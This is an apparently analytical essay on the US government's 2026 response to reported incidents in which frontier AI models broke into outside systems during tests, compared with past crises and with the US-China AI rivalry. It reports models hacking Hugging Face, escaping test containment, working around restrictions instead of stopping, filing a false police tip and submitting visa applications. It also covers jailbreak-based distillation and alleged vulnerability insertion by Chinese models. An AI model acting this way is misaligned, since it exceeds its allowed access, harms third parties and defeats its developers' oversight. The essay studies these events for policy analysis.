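Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it the week before. It later counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. The public was told who was responsible 12 days after the first of those actions, far sooner than in the anthrax case. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other online services. CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 outage, was one of the firms OpenAI hired to check its findings.

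Other companies had similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced them partly to a setup error. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the machines were connected to the internet. The error closely resembles the faulty grid test in the blackout example, though much less was at stake. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) made Meta's case public in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) made Google's public in September.

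On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times in October.

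### "Monitoring"

Some of the government's AI work in July had begun before anyone knew of the break-ins, so it wasn't a response to them. Trump signed the order on reviewing new models on June 2. The order also told agencies to prioritize defending their own networks against hackers, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) dates the launch of the voluntary review process to July 2, a week before the models reached Hugging Face.

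Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Combs (2026) reported the same day, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment. About a week later, with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the Oval Office, reporters there asked Trump whether he was considering controls on AI. He said he knew many of the people who ran the companies and added, "I don't want to restrict them."

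Congress was more direct, though it had little power to act quickly. On July 31 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to request a briefing. They were concerned that the models had overcome the company's controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. As the committee's minority, they could not compel answers. Altman had been on Capitol Hill that week and said he had discussed the hack with senators "a little bit", according to an article reposted by Interactive Brokers (2026).

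The most specific demands that month came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' full activity logs and commit $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's users build better defenses, according to the same article.

In early August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a hackers' conference in Las Vegas that the administration had written the June order "with an eye toward not making it regulatory", as CyberScoop (2026) paraphrased him. He said everyone was working toward the same goal and industry had been very sensitive to the security concerns. The voluntary testing also left out open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

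*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5 that the White House was also working with companies on safety measures it was keeping secret. According to the article, lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc", and the companies were offering ideas in the hope of keeping their federal contracts. Quiet cooperation may have been the fastest way to close security gaps, since the companies held the records and employed the people who understood the models, but outsiders cannot judge secret measures. By contrast, within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter had named a public commission with a deadline.

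### The accord

On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported that month. He was talking about extinction, not the break-ins, which nobody disputed. A week later he defended his hands-off policy by pointing to competition with China.

On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump hosted AI industry leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

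*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. Internal controls should monitor what frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should confirm that the controls work. An outside auditor should test the controls again, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

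Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of directors. For companies listed on the stock market, much of this is compulsory. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt. The act required independent audit committees, set up a board to oversee auditors and made it a crime, punishable by prison, for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Enron was a domestic company, so the lack of a foreign adversary doesn't by itself explain why the AI version of these checks is voluntary.

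The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

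Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the signed agreement was only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump again, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Altman did not sign for OpenAI. He was giving the keynote at its developer conference, and its president, Greg Brockman, attended the signing. Basu recounts that during the keynote *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's case looks more like the Boeing and Grenfell cases than like an accident. In those cases, anger grew as the public learned what the companies had known.

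### A task force and some subpoenas

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is one of the vice chairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of its start. The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

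The task force took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael's job is to build a system through which laboratories can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. No new rule requires these warnings, so the system presumably depends on the companies' cooperation and their fear of what the government might do if they kept quiet.

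The Federal Trade Commission took the only federal step that companies legally had to obey. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in a probe it had begun that summer. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

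A subpoena is serious, but consumer protection law is an awkward fit for these events. The victims of the break-ins were mostly other organizations, not customers whom OpenAI or Anthropic had deceived. To prove deception, the commission would need to show something like a gap between what a company told its customers about safety and what it knew. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, though it can negotiate a settlement that dictates the company's conduct, often for 20 years. As with the export controls in June, officials were using a power that Congress had written for another purpose.

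On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines make the accord more concrete, but they rest on the companies' agreement, and officials have announced no penalty for missing them.

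### What officials said they were responding to

Reporters linked nearly all of this to the break-ins, but officials did so less consistently. The officials' own statements are better evidence of their motives.

| Step | Date | Officials' own link to the break-ins | Legal force over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' letter to OpenAI | July 31 | Explicit | None |
| Kill-switch bill by Lieu and Moran | Late July | Explicit | None unless Congress passes it |
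| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September | None reported | None |
| White House accord | September 29 | A clause on unintended hacking | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | A warning about late reporting, and an Anthropic model as the first case | None |
| FTC subpoenas | Confirmed in mid-October | Reportedly sought documents on safety incidents | Companies must answer |
| Deadlines for auditors | December 3 | Indirect, through the accord | None |

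The accord is the hardest to classify. In Basu's judgment as a reporter, it was Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The clause on unintended hacking supports that judgment, because nobody would have thought to include it before July. But Trump presented the event as a celebration of American dominance and of an industry that could govern itself. He might have wanted a grand signing with the country's richest companies anyway, and the break-ins may have determined only the accord's terms.

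The link is clearer in October. The task force's complaint about delayed notification fits the Philadelphia police's complaint about Anthropic, and the task force's first case was an AI company's own mistake. No foreign state was involved in either. By then, at least, senior officials were treating a company's errors as a reason to act, and they had put an intelligence chief in charge of the response.

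Trump's position kept shifting. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported that month. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

### Culprits and partners

OpenAI and Anthropic helped the government write the standards after their models broke into companies, a role that a foreign intelligence service would not have had after a similar break-in. The government had good reasons to let them. OpenAI held many of the records of what its models had done. It gave Hugging Face's security team access to its strongest models for defense, and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. If the administration had treated the companies purely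 as offenders, it would have lost some of this help, or at least had to fight for it in court.

The government was also a customer of the companies that made the models. In June Trump signed a national security memorandum that directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The break-ins did not interrupt that effort. By October the Pentagon had a Super Intelligence Office to get AI tools to soldiers quickly, and existing programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner", according to a release carried by Soldier Systems (2026).

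Investors also had a stake. In an IPO prospectus leaked the same week as the accord, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A president who boasts about the stock market has an obvious reason not to damage companies this large.

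The companies spent heavily on lobbying, as federal disclosures collected by Axios show for the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | Lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total |

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, and members of both chambers of Congress.

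These figures can't prove that lobbying weakened the response to the break-ins. The quarter ended three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and much of the money had nothing to do with frontier AI. Meta's lobbyists, for example, worked on children's online safety. The companies also wanted different things. Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and some of Anthropic's lobbying was about AI safety standards, which the company generally favors. Days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Huang warned policymakers against "science fiction" fears in an Axios interview and suggested that some companies talk about safety because they hope for regulations that would give them an advantage.

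The figures show how much access these companies already had when they became the subject of the inquiry. That access is the practical difference between a domestic culprit and a foreign one, since no foreign intelligence service files lobbying disclosures or joins the White House meetings where officials decide what to do about it.

Washington can be harsh with an American AI company, as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March and the export controls of June show, but both measures came before the break-ins.

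### The bills in Congress

Two bills appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but only one of them was a reaction to it.

On July 23 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would give the Commerce Department emergency power and require major developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The break-in made the bill look well timed but was not the reason for it, since the sponsors had already been working from their earlier framework, the Great American AI Act.

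Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to the break-in itself with a kill-switch bill. It would require outside auditors accredited by the Commerce Department and create a position there to oversee AI security, according to a Reuters report carried by Lieu's office. The White House's accord also relies on outside auditors, but no government department accredits them.

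By December 4 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mostly in how much they would demand:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
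- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would take 18 months to begin.

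The proposals had grown stricter since the summer. July's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing some new laws on frontier AI, a limit the industry had long wanted. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act appears to respond to the 2026 break-ins, since Hugging Face is the kind of third party it describes.

The form claim predicts bills like these, which would give a civilian regulator power over companies, but none of them is law. If one passes in 2027, Congress may have taken no longer to act after OpenAI's disclosure than it took to create the Department of Homeland Security after September 11. If none passes, the bills will have failed, like the background checks that Congress rejected after Sandy Hook.

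### Talking to Beijing

RAND's players had wanted a back channel to China before any AI crisis began. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a similar arrangement, with a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this appeared in no written statement.

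No official has said on record that the break-ins led to these talks, but the break-ins did make the talks easier. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the model and its victim were both American, and that the victim's defenders used a Chinese model. Neither government had to accuse the other before discussing how to handle the next incident. If investigators had traced the intrusion to Chinese hackers, a channel for AI incidents would have been the place for Washington to protest.

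Rivals can also set up such channels. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, because both feared a war that neither wanted. When no adversary is to blame for an event, there is one less obstacle to cooperation, but the rivalry remains. In July 2026, while the Hugging Face investigation was under way, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology and threatened sanctions.

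The incident channel could matter more than the guardrails. If agents escaped and spread to rented machines in both countries, each government would need to tell the other quickly which machines to switch off, and the other would need to believe it. Whether the channel can do that depends on who answers it and what they may disclose, which neither government has published.

### Does this count as mobilization?

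By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, Washington had little to show in money, legal powers or agencies.

None of the news accounts of the accord or the task force mentions a new federal appropriation. The companies will pay for their own auditors. By contrast, Congress approved billions of dollars in emergency funding after September 11 and during the pandemic.

The executive branch gained no new power over AI companies. The FTC used a power it already had, and the bills that would create new powers have not passed. In December the president had much the same legal tools for ordering a dangerous model off the market as in June.

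The only new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is temporary. Its members are officials with other jobs, and its charter expires in February unless Trump extends it or replaces it with something permanent. Under the form claim, a civilian regulator would take charge when there is no enemy. Trump instead chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose usual business is foreign threats, to lead the force, and gave the reporting system to a Pentagon official. Clayton also knows something about auditors and boards, because he once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission.

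Washington's response fell short of mobilization, but it went further than the response to the CrowdStrike outage and kept growing through the autumn instead of fading with the news. Someone who believes mobilization requires a foreign adversary could fairly say that the result looks as predicted, with inquiries, an existing regulator and no new legal powers.

There are two reasons not to treat the 2026 response as evidence that mobilization depends on a foreign adversary. First, the harm was small, and small software breaches rarely prompt much government action even when a foreign actor is responsible, as SolarWinds showed. Second, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is a closer comparison, and it prompted less action than the 2026 incidents even though there was a state to blame. The 2026 incidents were more numerous and the cases differ in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign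 that a foreign adversary would have led to a stronger response.

Two other cases suggest that a foreign threat matters. The Commerce Department imposed the June export controls because it feared foreign misuse that had not happened. In July, American models broke into a company, and no comparable order followed. Hostility to Anthropic doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own from July 30 onward and faced no new restriction either. The reasons were partly practical. OpenAI had already locked away its unreleased model, so there was less for an order to stop, and Anthropic had by then made peace with the Commerce Department. Even so, officials took their strongest action of the year over possible foreign misuse rather than actual harm by a domestic company.

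The historical cases suggested that governments respond to the harm they expect. That would predict a stronger response than Washington gave in 2026, since the incidents continued and the models kept getting better at hacking. But in 2001 hardly anyone in Washington doubted that al-Qaeda would strike again if it could. In 2026 the heads of the AI companies disagreed about whether to expect anything worse, and the president had called the worst of the fears a hoax.

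## How do officials bring a foreign rival into events it did not cause?

Officials can describe the cause of an accident correctly and still bring in a foreign rival, by arguing that the rival will exploit the accident or that the rivalry makes a strict response too harmful. After the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, for example, the members of Congress who talked about China knew that an American company had sent out a faulty update. Claims like theirs are harder to check than a false accusation about a past event, because investigators have no evidence to examine from an attack that China has not made, as they had in the wreck of the *Maine*.

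### Speakers, threats and audiences

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, introduced the term securitization in the 1990s and developed the idea with Barry Buzan and others. In securitization, someone with authority, usually a political leader, tries to persuade an audience that something people value, such as the state or the economy, may not survive unless the government goes beyond its normal rules. The audience might be voters, legislators or allied governments. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, which allows the leader to get the requested money or powers.

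Wæver borrowed the idea of "speech acts" from philosophy. These are statements that perform an action, as a promise does. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the idea to AI, using the example of American officials who tell Europeans that relying on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. Max regards the outcome as uncertain, because European companies that have invested in the hardware and used it without trouble may not believe the warning.

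Securitization theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so calling a statement securitization does not mean that the speaker is lying. The theory doesn't require an enemy either, and Emmanuel Macron's declaration of war on the coronavirus fits it well. Its weakness is that the audience's acceptance is hard to observe, and officials who already have enough legal power may not need it. Howard Lutnick, for example, restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 by sending a letter and did not have to win a vote.

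### Five ways to talk about a break-in

Trump used the argument that regulation would lose the race with China eight days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. He told The Daily Signal that "we're looking at controls", but that he didn't want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China", which he said had "virtually no controls". That is wrong about Chinese law, which has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to undergo security assessments since 2023, though those rules mostly concern what the chatbots say. President Carter made a similar argument in 1979, when he gave dependence on foreign oil as a reason to keep nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

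Lutnick's June letter presented foreign rivals as the beneficiaries of an American failure. He restricted the models because foreign military intelligence might exploit a weakness in them, though no foreign agency had done so. Seven weeks later, the president used a foreign rival to argue against restrictions, so mentioning a rival evidently doesn't push policy in a particular direction.

Officials can also describe the rival as the next attacker, as the head of the federal cybersecurity agency did when she called the CrowdStrike outage a dress rehearsal for China. Companies do this too. Weeks after OpenAI's own models had hacked another company, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, warned that AI cyberattacks would be "ongoing" and "persistent", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*. He also warned against open-source models, many of which are Chinese and compete with OpenAI's.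 The warning about open-source models has some basis, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. But Axios reported that in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, British and American government evaluators found the newest Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind other frontier models at hacking.

Some members of Congress blamed the company or its model. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI to explain itself, and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, used the incident to argue for his earlier proposal that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order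 a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", when the model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. A separate bill from six House members would require accredited outside auditors.

The kill-switch bill is an attempt at securitization without a foreign adversary. Its sponsors describe a threat to human life or the economy, ask for an extraordinary power, and would give it to a security department. They had little anger to draw on. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that talk of machines going rogue was the wrong story and a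 distraction from the real problem. She is at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

The remaining option is to deny that there is much of a threat, as Trump did in September when he called the fear of extinction a "hoax". Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly told policymakers in July not to act on "science fiction", and added the race argument by warning that an overreaction could weaken America's competitive edge. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Trump has called AI "bigger than the internet ever was" and said that whoever wins with it will win. People who believe that have to explain why a technology strong enough to decide a contest between nations would be safe as long as Americans were ahead.

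### The week of July 21

OpenAI's disclosure came during a separate dispute over a Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 five days earlier, and its performance set off a fall in American technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, was the main official in both matters.

| Date | OpenAI's break-in | Moonshot |
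|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion that week, culprit unknown | Release of Kimi K3 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| July 22 | | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions |
| July 23 | A White House official says Kratsios is "monitoring" the incident | Evaluators publish their results on K3 |
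| July 27 | | China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation |
| July 29 | Trump says "we're looking at controls" | |

Bessent made his threat in a post reproduced by PC Watch (2026), a Japanese technology site. "Open source is not open season on American IP", he wrote, and when Chinese firms' covert copying amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. The US trade representative and a senior State Department official made similar accusations that week.

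The administration threatened Moonshot, a Chinese company, just after OpenAI announced that its models had hacked another company. Moonshot had released a very good model and alarmed the stock market, which explains the timing more simply than an attempt to divert attention from OpenAI. Earlier in July, a senior White House official had already told reporters that the administration might act on Chinese open-source models, according to Semafor. Kratsios would probably have accused Moonshot that week even if OpenAI had announced nothing.

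The facts of the two cases could explain the difference in tone. Officials had accused Moonshot of covert and deliberate copying, whereas OpenAI had lost control of a test, admitted it and was helping the victim. Sanctions and trade lists also suited a foreign company like Moonshot. Officials could have sent OpenAI an export order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June, but they had justified that order by the fear of foreign misuse, which had nothing to do with the break-in. The threat to Moonshot was less firm than it sounded, though, because talks about putting it on the Entity List were still "preliminary" in late July, according to an official cited by Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

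The administration had punished Anthropic in March and again in June, but in July it was defending the company's property against an alleged foreign thief. Once a foreign rival was involved, officials had a reason to treat a company they distrusted as a national asset.

### What Moonshot was accused of

AI companies commonly use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Axios reported that Kratsios accepted this but objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

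He wrote in his posts that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid notice, according to CyberScoop. He also said the company had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu reported for Reuters.

Other evidence supports this. The Next Web reports that in February Anthropic named Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax as the Chinese companies behind 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. In an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask and that its writing resembles Fable's. Neither observation is proof, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude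 wrote, and a model can pick up Claude's name and style from it.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying it lacked evidence and legal backing. The spokesperson pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after the American ones they had supposedly copied. This argument is somewhat persuasive here, since Fable was offline for 18 days in June and Kimi K3 came out 16 days after Fable returned. But companies often use distillation late in training, so a short interval doesn't rule it out.

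The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies train on Chinese models. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, used text generated by an earlier Kimi model to train its own model, Inkling. The cases differ, though, because Moonshot publishes its weights for anyone to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to train on Claude's outputs, and the Chinese companies allegedly used fake accounts to get around that.

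On balance the accusation is plausible, and Anthropic's February figures are the most specific support for it. The government had not shown its own evidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that week that it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

### The dispute in April

The accusation was also not new. When the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors in early 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where companies could share information about threats, partly to stop adversaries from distilling models, according to a Fudan University analysis of American policy.

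On April 23, 2026, Kratsios sent a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). He wrote that foreign organizations, mainly in China, were using jailbreaks and networks of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would warn AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. He argued that the copies were weaker than the originals but cheaper, and that their makers could remove the safety measures. In Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called such copying "a serious national security threat".

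Meanwhile, on April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of organizations that extract American models and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for May. Chan also said that separating illicit distillation from ordinary use would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

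By July the administration had a memorandum, a bill and a list of possible punishments ready for Chinese companies. Its closest equivalent for an American company whose model escaped from a test was the export order it had improvised against Anthropic in June, which concerned foreign users.

### Hugging Face's Chinese helper

Hugging Face had investigated the break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Sherman recounts. Its staff first tried leading American models, but to analyze the attack they had to submit the attacker's actual commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one.

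Sherman argues that policymakers should stop sorting models into good and bad by country. If Washington had banned Chinese models, an American company would have had a harder time defending itself against another American company's agents. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that China's government uses AI in ways that threaten the United States.

McGuire has a serious reason for favoring a ban. AI models write a growing share of the world's software, and he cites evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities when the user appears to be a US government employee. Nobody can reliably find such behavior by inspecting a model's weights. His plan would stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and stop anyone from running them on American chips. It would not punish individuals for downloading one, but it would probably have ruled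 out what Hugging Face did.

The risk McGuire describes is greater when a model writes software than when it helps experts read an attacker's commands, so a ban could exempt security work. American companies could also give known defenders access to models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the break-in. Although the episode is good evidence against a blanket ban, it is only weak evidence that Chinese models are safe.

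### An arrest at OpenAI

In October officials connected a different kind of incident to the AI race. OpenAI staff had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on September 30, and on October 9 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's new AI task force, said the case "underscores why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative" and why Trump's creation of the task force was so important. He also promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats".

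Prosecutors accused the engineer only of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which is a wiretapping offense. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. The *Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), reported that the government had not said whether he was acting alone or for a foreign government.

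Three days after the arrest became public, Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and that the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep up with American AI, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). In these statements, he neither accused the engineer of spying for a state nor named China. But people generally take official talk of an AI race to mean the race with China, so listeners could easily connect a Saudi engineer's alleged crime to Beijing. George W. Bush's listeners made a similar connection when he alternated between talking about Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda.

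Clayton had grounds for suspicion. OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, encrypted and designed to evade detection, and in 2024 prosecutors had indicted a former Google engineer for passing AI secrets to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His use of the arrest to justify the task force is less convincing. Trump announced the task force before the arrest, after months of incidents involving American models. At its first meeting, it set up subcommittees on critical infrastructure, on reporting and response, and on law enforcement and responsibility. Most of that agenda would be needed even if no foreigner had tried to steal anything.

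The FBI also treated the two kinds of incident differently in public. It declined to comment on the Hugging Face break-in, but in October its director called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, saw the speed and publicity of the arrest as a sign of how high the stakes had become for the government. But an arrest naturally brings publicity, and agents had nobody to arrest in July.

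### Does the race argument hold up?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri finds this belief in speeches by Vice President JD Vance and in submissions to the government by OpenAI and Google. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

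Abiri argues that the belief depends on three false assumptions. It assumes that a lead lasts, but the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It also assumes that rules slow companies down, but Abiri thinks clear rules can speed them up by reducing uncertainty. Finally, it assumes that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer, when it may only spread dangerous abilities sooner. Abiri adds that the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story.

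The point about interests explains why people repeat the argument but doesn't refute it. Abiri's claim that rules help innovation is also fairly weak for AI, because much of the research behind it is about environmental regulation. The claim about short leads is stronger, but it can support the opposite conclusion.

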